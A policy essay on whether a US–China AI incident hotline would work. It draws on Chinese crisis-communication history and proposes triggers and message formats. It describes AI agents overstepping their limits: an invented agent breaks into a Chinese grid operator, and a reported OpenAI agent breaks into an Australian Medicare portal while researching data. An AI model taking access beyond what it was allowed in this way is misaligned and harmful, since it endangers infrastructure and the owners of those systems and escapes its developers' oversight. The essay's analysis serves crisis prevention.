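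China treats its lines with other governments in a similar way. It has ignored calls from the Philippines when relations were bad and agreed to a new naval line with Vietnam when relations were good. Zhao notes that Beijing opened a hotline with Taiwan in 2015 but suspended it the next year, after a president less friendly to unification took office. According to Carnegie Endowment (2021), Chinese officials also suspended contact with Washington during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996.

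Chinese writing on crises gives this conduct some support. *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, comments on several translated texts and discusses two Chinese scholars who think good crisis management can include escalation. Amanda Hsiao concludes that they aim to protect or advance China's interests without starting a war, rather than to calm the situation as soon as possible. One of the two, Zhang Tuosheng of Peking University, calls this "fighting without breaking".

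The PLA's teaching is more mixed than its critics suggest. The Pacific Forum paper quotes a passage on military coercion from PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020), a textbook for senior officers. The textbook describes a crisis as a chance to test an opponent and reach a new balance. But refusing every call would go against its advice that countries with conflicting interests use hotlines, emergency contacts and special envoys so that officials can control an incident immediately and where it occurs.

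Displeasure explains well why Chinese officials stayed silent in August 2022 and refused a call in February 2023, when the Chinese spokesman complained that Washington had spoiled the atmosphere for a conversation. It is harder to see what leverage Beijing gained by refusing in 2023. After the Hainan collision, Beijing held 24 Americans and their aircraft, so waiting put pressure on Washington. It held nothing comparable when Austin asked for a call about the balloon, which the US had already shot down.

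Neither motive explains October 2020 very well. Washington had recently rejected China's claims in the South China Sea and ordered it to close its Houston consulate, and the PLA had raised its readiness and begun large exercises, according to the South China Morning Post. Beijing had plenty of reasons to show anger, but Li took Milley's call. International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* credits messages through defense channels with helping to calm the situation.

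The Jamestown analysis offers a way to reconcile these cases: Beijing answers when it fears escalation and otherwise stays silent. In 2020 the PLA thought an attack might be coming. In 2023 the shootdown was over, and nobody expected another. This fits the military textbook, which says that accidental crises usually carry a rather small risk of getting out of control and that deliberate ones carry a larger risk. A Chinese officer taught this might consider an American apology for an accident less urgent than a promise not to attack.

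Zhang disagrees about accidents, arguing in the 2011 study *Research on China’s Behavior in International Military Security Crises* that even an unexpected incident with limited consequences can quickly become dangerous if one side misjudges what kind of crisis it is. This is close to the American argument for an AI channel.

After the Hainan collision, Chinese officials failed to answer at least partly because they didn't know what had happened. Silence is therefore not always a sign that Beijing is calm, although the Jamestown analysis comes close to treating it as one. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* warns that American leaders may misread delayed replies. An American official who took silence for a lack of concern could miss the period in which the PLA was most confused.

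### A safety net for American patrols

Another explanation, from which Freeman and McFarland take their title, is that Beijing wants American military activity near China to stop, and a hotline would make that activity less risky. On this view, a hotline is like a seatbelt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. Michael Green, who advised two US presidents on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Chinese want the Americans "to be anxious and nervous".

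Geography makes this concern stronger than it was in the Cold War. American and Soviet forces met all over the world, but the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that most worrying encounters between American and Chinese forces happen close to territory that China holds or claims. A safety rule for these encounters therefore protects American patrols near China far more often than Chinese patrols near the United States.

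Some Chinese scholars add that the two sides are too unequal for Cold War methods. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China can't be as open as the stronger United States when the two build crisis arrangements. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. These arguments help explain why China resists sharing information, but not directly why it would refuse to receive information from others.

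The fear of encouraging American patrols fits the cases of 2001, 2009 and 2016, which all involved surveillance in or over the South China Sea. It doesn't fit the Belgrade bombing, which had nothing to do with patrols near China, and it fits the balloon incident poorly because the Chinese craft was over the United States. It also doesn't easily explain why the 2020 call succeeded. That call concerned islands in the South China Sea, where this fear should have made Beijing most reluctant to reassure Washington that a hotline worked.

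Chinese maritime experts are also divided. Hu wants a hotline between the two countries' regional commanders, and the scholar Liu Mei has proposed one between their coast guards. These proposals suggest that neither believes all hotlines help the US Navy. However, Joel Wuthnow, who commented on the translated texts, cautions that senior PLA officers may not share the views of civilian scholars.

### Distrust of American explanations

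Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation, Fortune reported after the balloon incident. An article in Asia Times argues that Beijing genuinely believes it is under attack from the United States and that its own actions are defensive. If so, an American who calls to explain an accident would seem to be making an excuse.

Beijing's response to the report on the Belgrade bombing is consistent with distrust. But distrust is a better reason to reject an explanation than to refuse to hear it. Moscow distrusted Lyndon Johnson in 1967, yet it read his denial and asked its ships to check it. In 2020 the PLA wanted to hear from Milley because it distrusted Washington, and it asked for another call two months later.

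Freeman and McFarland credit part of the success of Milley's 2020 call to retired officers and scholars in unofficial dialogues, who passed Chinese concerns to the Pentagon. Milley could therefore address the specific attack that the PLA feared. In 1999, Clinton could not yet explain the accidental bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2023, Austin wanted to discuss the shooting down of a Chinese balloon, which Washington intended to defend.

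In these cases, lack of authority best explains delays of several hours, and displeasure the refusals that lasted for days. Officials seem to answer despite both when they really fear an attack. The concern about American patrols probably matters more when the governments negotiate a line than when someone calls on it.

### American refusals

Washington has also cut off contacts to show displeasure. Blinken postponed his trip to Beijing the day before Austin asked for a call about the balloon, so Chinese officials had just seen Washington put off a meeting for political reasons. When Beijing later turned down a meeting with Austin, it blamed Washington for the trouble between the two militaries, according to USIP's *U.S.-China Crisis Communications in Dire Straits*. US sanctions on China's defense minister, Li Shangfu, had made it easier for Beijing to argue this.

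The United States also let the talks on AI lapse. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue begun in Geneva. He recalled that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

Washington has also dismissed a warning from Beijing. In 1950 Beijing signaled through intermediaries that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line between North and South Korea. Freeman and McFarland note that Washington did not ask Beijing whether to take these warnings seriously. China then entered the war. Zhang contrasts this with 1965, when Beijing sent word that it would not send troops to southern Vietnam and that American forces must not cross the 17th parallel. Washington apparently listened, since it never launched a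 ground war against North Vietnam.

None of these examples is a refusal to take an emergency call. The PLA's request on December 31, 2020, is the closest in the table to a Chinese emergency request, and Milley and Li did not speak until eight days later. It isn't known who chose the date or how urgent the request was. Americans requested most of the other calls, so the record gives less evidence of how quickly Washington would answer than of how quickly Beijing would.

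### What the explanations predict for an AI channel

If Chinese officials stay silent because they lack authority, better procedures would help. Beijing could authorize specific technical staff to receive certain messages and reply on agreed forms. Text would suit this better than voice, because nobody would have to improvise. Ruhl has suggested a way to acknowledge a message without formally replying, which would let a duty officer confirm that someone had read an alert while the leadership decided what to say.

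The satellite warnings are the closest precedent, since they concern a technical danger and go straight to specialists. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh want AI notices to go straight to specialists too. But if Zhao is right about the office in Zhongnanhai, an alert would probably go there first unless Beijing made another exception. Beijing would therefore be making a meaningful concession if it named a technical recipient.

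An exchange from September 2026 suggests that Chinese officials may not be free to say much. On September 24, a New York Times reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China had agreed to the emergency AI line that Scott Bessent had described. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to what Beijing had already published about the trade talks and suggested asking the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). China announced the agreement two days later. This is only limited evidence, since spokespeople in every capital avoid questions before a summit, but it does suggest that American officials shouldn't rely on the foreign ministry alone for a quick answer.

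If Chinese officials leave calls unanswered to show displeasure, forms and duty officers would make little difference. The channel might work for small accidents but fail after one that killed Chinese citizens or happened during a dispute over Taiwan. Privacy might help slightly. Zhao says Beijing prefers private, bilateral contact when it seriously fears escalation, and uses multilateral meetings for publicity. Both governments could agree not to announce who had called or declined. But the Pentagon publicized Beijing's refusal in 2023 within three days, and an administration under pressure at home would be tempted to do it again.

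Chinese officials are likelier to answer when they are afraid, which is more encouraging. They would therefore be most willing to talk while an American AI system was still spreading through their networks, which is also when speed matters most.

The worry about American patrols should matter less for civilian AI, because a warning that a laboratory in California has lost control of a model doesn't make it safer for the US Navy to sail near China. China also has its own frontier developers, so it could need the same protection. But a similar worry could arise if an American agent broke into a Chinese network. Beijing might suspect that the channel gave US intelligence agencies an excuse for hacking, because they could always say that the agent had escaped from a test. The worry about patrols would return if the system was a military drone in the South China Sea. Keeping such drones on the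 defense lines, as Godek and Elmgren propose, would at least protect the civilian channel from that objection.

If the main obstacle is distrust, Chinese staff would answer an alert but doubt its contents, and Washington would still have to persuade them that it was accurate.

### Whether a new line would fail like the old ones

Sceptics point out that the two presidents had already had a direct line for almost three years when the planes collided off Hainan. An analysis from the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, argues that American officials drew the wrong lesson by asking for more lines when the problem was that nobody had answered. The Pacific Forum paper argues that another hotline would give Washington false hope, and that it should instead improve how its own agencies coordinate in a crisis.

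Freeman and McFarland show that Beijing has often negotiated communication arrangements to repair relations after a bad period. The talks that produced the presidential line followed the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. Two military agreements followed the American indictment of Chinese hackers in 2014, and the crisis communications working group followed the tensions of 2020. The AI agreement of September 2026 also came as relations were improving. Given this record, the agreement is better evidence that Beijing wanted a successful summit than that it will answer an alert during a crisis.

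I would need to see a contrary case before rejecting that conclusion for live calls, and the only good candidate in the record is from 2020.

 The sceptics are probably right that a phone line for AI would go unanswered when Beijing was angry.

A written notification avoids much of this problem because no one has to pick up. Washington could send a message saying that an American AI agent had escaped, what it was doing and how to block it. Chinese technicians could use the message even if their leaders refused to speak to anyone in Washington. Notifications can also continue when only one side is sending them. In 2023, the United States kept sending nuclear treaty notices to Moscow for months after Moscow had stopped sending its own. China lost very little by refusing Austin's call, but it would suffer most of the harm from ignoring a warning like this.

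Someone still has to read a written message and pass it on, so an inbox that nobody watches at night is no better than an unanswered phone. The recipients may also do nothing, as the Chinese crew did in 2016 after acknowledging the American radio messages. The US embassy can already deliver a note, but it would go to diplomats, who in 2001 took most of a day to receive the ambassador. An agreed address could get the warning to people who know what to do with it.

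Freeman and McFarland propose that Washington keep negotiating with Beijing but put more effort into contacts that Beijing is less likely to cut off, such as unofficial dialogues and low-profile meetings like those the two governments held from the 1950s until 1971. They also suggest a nonpartisan coordinator attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when the presidency changed hands. An office that exchanged dull technical notices about AI might also survive, because suspending it would attract little attention.

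One-way messages also work only when the side with the information chooses to send it. If a Chinese system were attacking American networks, Washington would need Beijing to write first or to answer a question, and the September texts don't require Beijing to do either.

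## Whether an answered call would help in an AI incident

Suppose the AI channel works as its supporters hope, and duty officers in both capitals read messages at any hour and reply quickly, whatever Chinese officials did in earlier crises. The two governments could still end up in a confrontation if the officer who replies knows no more than the one who asked. A hypothetical example shows when each side would learn something useful.

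### The first 24 hours of an invented break-in

An American AI company has an agent researching electricity use around the world. The agent can't find public figures for one Chinese province, so it breaks into the network of the province's power operator. It is 9 a.m. on Tuesday in Beijing and 9 p.m. on Monday in Washington. The table assumes that the company is honest and quick.

| Hours after the break-in | What the company knows | What Washington knows | What Beijing knows |
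| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Its agent is working on a routine task | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | Nothing new | Nothing | A fast, skilled intruder is collecting passwords through rented servers in Virginia |
| 6 | Nothing new | Beijing has sent a question, with the servers' addresses | The intruder has reached a machine that connects to the grid's controls, and officials suspect an American attack |
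| 8 | Nothing new | No US agency admits to an operation | Washington denies responsibility, but the intruder is still active |
| 12 | The firm that rents out the servers has called to ask what they are doing | The servers' customer is an AI company | Washington is tracing the servers |
| 15 | The intruder is its own agent, which it has now stopped | The agent belongs to the company | The activity has stopped, for no obvious reason |
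| 18 | Most of what the agent did, but not whether it left a way back in | The company's account, which it sends to Beijing | What Washington says the agent did, and where to look for traces |
| 24 | Two other agents may have done something similar | Beijing is still checking | Most of the traces are where Washington said, but one stolen password was missing from the list |

Even though the channel works perfectly, Washington can't tell Beijing what Beijing most wants to know for the first 15 hours. At hour 8, the American officer can honestly write only that Washington knows of no US government operation and is looking for the source. Adding that no American was involved would be a mistake, because if Washington had to withdraw that claim at hour 15, Beijing would have reason to doubt the detailed account at hour 18. Thomas Pickering had this problem in 1999, when he had to explain away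 early American statements about the Belgrade bombing.

An AI accident can be harder to clear up than the accidents war games usually include. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had AI models play opponents in simulated nuclear crises. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* explains that the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one. Only that model had the information that the move was an accident, while its opponent saw just the move. In the power-operator example, neither government knows at first that an accident has happened, so the innocent side has no explanation to offer.

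The example's timeline is also optimistic. The company recognizes its agent three hours after the call, whereas OpenAI took a week in the Hugging Face intrusion. At OpenAI's pace, Beijing would have had only the hour 8 denial to go on for several more days.

The call could still help before anyone can explain the break-in. Once Washington has traced the servers at hour 12, it can ask the firm that rents them out to disconnect them. That would protect the Chinese grid whatever Beijing believed about the cause.

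Al-Sayed (2026), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, warns in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that such a break-in could become much more dangerous if an agent got into military or nuclear command systems that share networks with civilian ones. The danger applies to both countries. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that Washington might consider using nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which could include cyberattacks.

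### How much a denial is worth

The effect of Washington's reply depends on how likely a guilty government would be to send the same reply. The numbers here are illustrative, and the method is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

If Beijing thinks, before any reply, that the break-in was 70% likely to be deliberate, it would expect 70 of 100 such cases to be deliberate and 30 to be accidents. A guilty government would deny responsibility 80% of the time, producing 56 denials. An innocent one would do so only 90% of the time, producing 27, because officials sometimes say nothing until they are sure. Of the 83 denials, 56 would come from guilty governments, so a denial would lower Beijing's suspicion only from 70% to about 67%.

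Now suppose Washington sends details that Beijing can check, and that an innocent government would manage this 90% of the time but a guilty one only 10%. Beijing would then receive such messages from 27 of 30 innocent senders and 7 of 70 guilty ones, so the chance that the act was deliberate would fall to 7 in 34, or about 21%.

The table adds three variations. Beijing starts at 70% in every row.

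| What Beijing receives | How often a guilty sender would do this | How often an innocent sender would do this | Chance that the act was deliberate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No denial | 20% | 10% | 82% |
| A bare denial | 80% | 90% | 67% |
| Checkable details | 10% | 90% | 21% |
| Checkable details, when innocent senders often lack them | 10% | 30% | 44% |
| Checkable details, when guilty senders often fake them | 50% | 90% | 56% |

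A denial without details is still worth sending, because Beijing would find silence more suspicious. Details help much less if American companies are usually too slow to provide them, or if governments learn to invent them.

The effect also depends on Beijing's starting estimate. If Beijing were already 95% sure of an attack, the same checkable details would lower its estimate only to 68%. Washington might be as hard to reassure. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Stella Biderman, who leads the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, said that people would have considered it "an act of cyberwarfare" if the model had been Chinese. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes her remark in a discussion of how Americans might blame the wrong country for an attack on their power grid.

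The calculation depends most on the assumption that guilty senders would provide the details only 10% of the time. An accurate description of the break-in doesn't by itself prove innocence, because an attacker also knows where it left its files. Some details are more convincing because a guilty sender would lose something by revealing them. For example, a spy agency that listed every stolen password and every hidden way back into the network would lose its access. An attacker that had already taken what it wanted would lose less, so Beijing should find the list less reassuring if data had already left the network.

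Evidence of the agent's purpose would help more. The company could show the instructions it gave the agent, though a government could forge these. A record of the same agent breaking into organizations in friendly countries would be harder to forge, particularly if those organizations confirmed it. American companies could have supplied such evidence in 2026, when their agents broke into an American company's systems and an Australian government service.

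### How Australia learned about OpenAI's agent

The Australian case is the best real test of how quickly such details reach a government. Much of the account below comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released to parliament in November 2026. Information Age arranged them into a timeline.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 (still June 18 in the United States), it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with data about Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, which runs the portal, apparently noticed nothing. According to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI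 agent*, the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It didn't tell Australia for another four weeks, until 2:42 a.m. on September 10, when it emailed an address that Services Australia uses for cybersecurity tips from the public.

OpenAI's email contained the right kind of information. OpenAI explained that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, taken credentials or kept its access. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Australian technicians could check much of OpenAI's account on their own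 server.

But the message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency began to validate the report after the weekend, on Monday, September 14, and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the break-in until nine days after the email.

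By the morning of September 24, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had told the public about the breach. He said that "at this stage" no one was believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the company's delay drew criticism.

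An international hotline would have saved little of this time. OpenAI took almost 12 weeks to find the break-in and write to Australia, and the news then took nine days to reach senior officials. A hotline could have shortened only the nine days, by taking the warning straight to a staffed office.

The case also gives reason to doubt that checkable details would reassure Beijing quickly. Australia is a US ally and had no obvious reason to suspect an attack, yet its technicians took five days after the email arrived to confirm the flaw. Chinese technicians would work faster with a live intruder near the grid, but they would also look harder for signs of deception. In the invented example, Beijing's estimate might well still be near 67% at hour 24.

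### When a company knows first

Al-Sayed's main objection to copying the Washington–Moscow centers is that they carry news about the two governments' own actions, so the government sending a notice already has the facts. In an AI incident, a private company has the facts, and US rules only encourage companies to cooperate. Some of the 2026 break-ins came to light only because the companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed concludes that a copy of the nuclear centers would be pointless unless governments regulate AI companies and have ways to hold them accountable.

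Al-Sayed's word "pointless" is too strong. In the invented example, no reporting law is needed because the victim notices the intruder and asks about it, and Washington traces the agent through the firm that rents out the servers. But Al-Sayed is right about break-ins that the victim misses, like the Australian one, because only the company can report them.

A company may keep quiet because it fears lawsuits, new regulation, embarrassment or a hostile response from the foreign government. If the victim is Chinese, American politicians might also ask why the company's agent was in a Chinese network.

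American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones, but none of the Chinese ones, publicly released detailed information on novel risks from their products. The review did not measure what companies tell their governments privately, so Beijing may know more than the public does. But outsiders would have trouble telling whether a Chinese company had found no accidents or had hidden them.

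Karson and Koh accept that poor domestic information could cause confusion between the two governments, and want both to improve domestic reporting alongside the channel. The US administration's AI Action Plan already directs CAISI, the office that tests frontier models, to establish standards for responding to AI incidents. Those standards could require a company to call a staffed government number as soon as it suspects that its agent has entered someone else's network. Companies would be less tempted to wait if they were protected from penalties for reporting promptly and penalized for hiding an incident.

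*Incident reporting* contains a similar idea, a proposed US–China system in which reports would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive because the two sides distrust each other. Voluntary reporting is sensible between governments, since neither can force the other to report, but it is less convincing as a rule for companies. OpenAI reported the break-in to Australia four weeks after its security team had recorded it, and a voluntary rule would have permitted that delay.

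### What a warning gives away

Washington may be least willing to share the details that would best persuade Beijing. A description of how the agent got in would show what an American model can do and where the company's monitoring failed. It may also reveal a software flaw that exists in other networks, including American ones. Beijing would face the same problem when it replied, because confirming the traces would show Washington which machines the Chinese operator monitors and what the operator had missed.

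China may have another reason to withhold information. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI risks partly as a threat to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. An official with that concern might hesitate to tell Washington that a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control, or that an American one had got near the power grid.

EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he cautions that distrust could hinder them. A warning about an incident reveals less if it describes what happened on the victim's network (which machines the agent entered, what it changed there and which passwords it took) rather than the model. OpenAI's email to Australia was roughly limited to these details.

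*Incident reporting* calls for a fuller summary that would include a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how it performs. If the company has already published one, attaching it has no downside. If the agent runs on an unreleased model, as it might in an internal test, the company and Washington would probably argue over what to include while Beijing waited. The emergency message should leave the model card out.

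A security hole in widely used software is a harder case. The Chinese operator can't close it without learning what it is, but once Beijing knows, it could use the same hole against others. Washington could warn Beijing and the software's maker at the same time, so that work on a fix started immediately. This would not remove the risk, but withholding the information would leave the Chinese grid open to further intrusions, which might be deliberate.

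### False messages

A government that falsely blamed its own attack on an escaped agent would gain time while the other side checked. A government could also report an incident that never happened to see which systems the other side disconnected. A criminal group or a third government might try to forge a message from either capital. Lonergan points out that the September agreement includes no way to verify anything.

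Authentication codes can guard against forged messages, as they do on other secure lines, but they can't stop a real government from lying. The receiver has to rely on its own observations, as the Soviet navy did when it checked Johnson's account of where the American carriers were.

A reputation for accuracy would also help. If Washington had sent 50 routine notices over two years and Chinese technicians had found them correct, they would have some reason to believe the next one. A government could build such a record and then use it to deceive the other side, but this would work only once. It could not then use the channel for real accidents, and a country with many frontier developers should expect more of them.

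The duty officer may also send a false denial without knowing it. Only a few people might know about a secret American operation, and an officer asking around at 5 a.m. could miss them. Beijing would know this could happen, which is another reason it should give little weight to the reply at hour 8.

### False confidence

A channel could make leaders careless. They might deploy riskier systems because they expect to be able to explain an accident, or delay protecting their own networks while they wait for an answer. Little evidence justifies such confidence. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines and catastrophic risks, reports high uncertainty about how well hotlines work in crises and notes that their most important use, limiting or ending a war fought with weapons of mass destruction, remains untested.

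The same study warns that existing hotlines might fail during cyber operations. An AI agent loose in government networks could disable the channel or read its messages, even unintentionally. The channel therefore needs equipment separate from ordinary office networks, and a backup that doesn't depend on them.

The Chinese operator in the example should disconnect the machine that leads to the grid's controls without waiting for Washington to answer Beijing's question, because disconnecting it harms nobody in the United States. The channel is useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether to accuse Washington publicly or break into American networks in return. If leaders had only the few minutes that the experts quoted by AsiaOne feared, the details that arrive at hour 18 would come too late.

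Some mistakes would never reach the channel. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, takes the story from CNN.

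Beijing could not have warned Washington about this error because it had no way of knowing about the report. Washington could have asked about the ship, but officials who believed the intelligence would have worried about alerting the crew, and would have expected a denial whether or not the report was true. Someone inside the American command needed to check the model's work. An incident channel can't replace that check, and leaders who relied on the channel might be slower to fund the check.

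### When to send an alert

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. But he argues that the United States and China have not yet agreed which incidents call for a warning or what each side should do after receiving one. Until they do, one side could misread a technical event as an attack, according to EconoTimes' summary.

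Shared criteria for reporting incidents would make alerts and silence easier to interpret. If the two sides had agreed to report every break-in by an AI agent, Beijing would know that an alert was routine and not a veiled threat. It could also draw conclusions from Washington's silence. At present, silence might mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that officials thought the incident too small to mention.

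LaRoche's argument applies less to questions than to warnings. In the example, Beijing doesn't need an agreed definition to ask who is using some servers in Virginia. The governments could therefore open the channel for questions immediately and work on the criteria for warnings later. They have not yet published rules for either.

The choice of criteria matters as much as having them. *Incident reporting* would count a disruption of critical infrastructure that lasted more than an hour. Neither the invented break-in nor the Australian one disrupted anything, so neither would qualify. Karson and Koh require large-scale danger to life or property, which might exclude the invented case until hour 6, when the agent reaches the machine next to the grid's controls. A victim can become suspicious long before any damage, so a threshold meant to prevent misattribution should depend on where the agent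 is.

Three triggers would cover most of the dangerous cases:

- An AI agent enters a government, military or critical infrastructure network in the other country without permission, whether or not it does any damage.
- A developer can't stop a frontier model that is acting outside the developer's own systems.
- Someone steals the weights of a frontier model that could carry out serious cyberattacks.

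Like the 1971 nuclear agreement, the rule should cover unexplained incidents. The deadline should run from when a company has good reason to suspect that its agent was involved, because proof could take weeks. *Incident reporting* allows 48 hours, which is reasonable for a full account but much too long for a first notice, since Beijing already has serious suspicions at hour 6 in the example. The company could have two hours to call its government, which could have another hour to send a short alert.

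A threshold this low might produce a very large number of notices, especially after a company searches billions of old runs. The governments could handle this by separating live incidents from finished ones. If the agent is still active or may be able to get back in, the alert would go to the duty officer. If the company stopped the agent months ago and has found no remaining access, the notice could go in a weekly technical message. The Australian break-in would have belonged in the weekly message by the time OpenAI found it, and the Australian government would still have learned of it weeks sooner.

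### What a useful message contains

*Incident reporting* suggests a short summary that covers the nature of the failure, whether anyone has contained it, its impact and what the sender will do next, as well as the model card. The example shows what else Beijing would need. A full message should include:

- an authentication code, the time, and a number that links it to earlier messages about the same incident
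- what the sender knows, what it only suspects, and whether it has asked its military and intelligence agencies about the incident
- the networks the agent entered, with times and server addresses
- whether the agent is still running, and how the receiver can block it
- every file the agent created or changed, and every password it took
- what the company had asked the agent to do, and which other organizations it broke into
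- what the sender wants the receiver to do, such as preserve records or hold off on retaliation
- a technical contact, and the time of the next message

Nobody could complete this form at hour 8. The sender should leave most of it blank in the first message and say that corrections will follow. If both governments agree in advance that early messages are provisional, a correction at hour 15 will look less like a change of story. They should also agree that sending a message is not an admission of legal liability.

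The list of files and passwords is the most persuasive part of the message. It is also the most useful, because Chinese technicians can use it to clean their network even if they don't believe the stated cause. The time of the next message is easy to overlook, but an official who knows that more information will come at 3 a.m. has a reason to postpone a decision until then.

### Tests and exercises

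A daily test message would show that the link works, but in Australia OpenAI's email arrived immediately and then went unread until someone checked the inbox. A better test would start with a company's security team, end with a technician at a power operator in the other country, and measure how long each step took. Some of these tests should come without warning, at night and on holidays, since the Hainan collision happened on a Sunday and the Australian warning went unread over a weekend.

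The two governments could also test whether their technicians can verify the technical details the other side sends. Beijing could set up an isolated server with no real data. An American team would leave a few harmless files on it and describe them in a standard message, and Chinese technicians would try to find the files using only that message. The teams would then swap roles. If the checking took five days, as it did in Australia, leaders would know not to expect reassurance within 24 hours.

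Al-Sayed suggests that agreeing on the forms, with their short, fixed messages, could make governments think through technical and organizational questions they have so far avoided. An exercise would push them further. Officials could play through the power-operator case with the AI company and the firm that rents out its servers, with each team seeing only its own column of the table. The organizers could make Washington's first denial turn out to be wrong, or slip in a forged message.

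One version of the scenario should involve a criminal in a third country who rents servers in Virginia and uses them to run an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model. Each government would at first suspect the other, and neither could clear itself by producing the instructions the agent was given.
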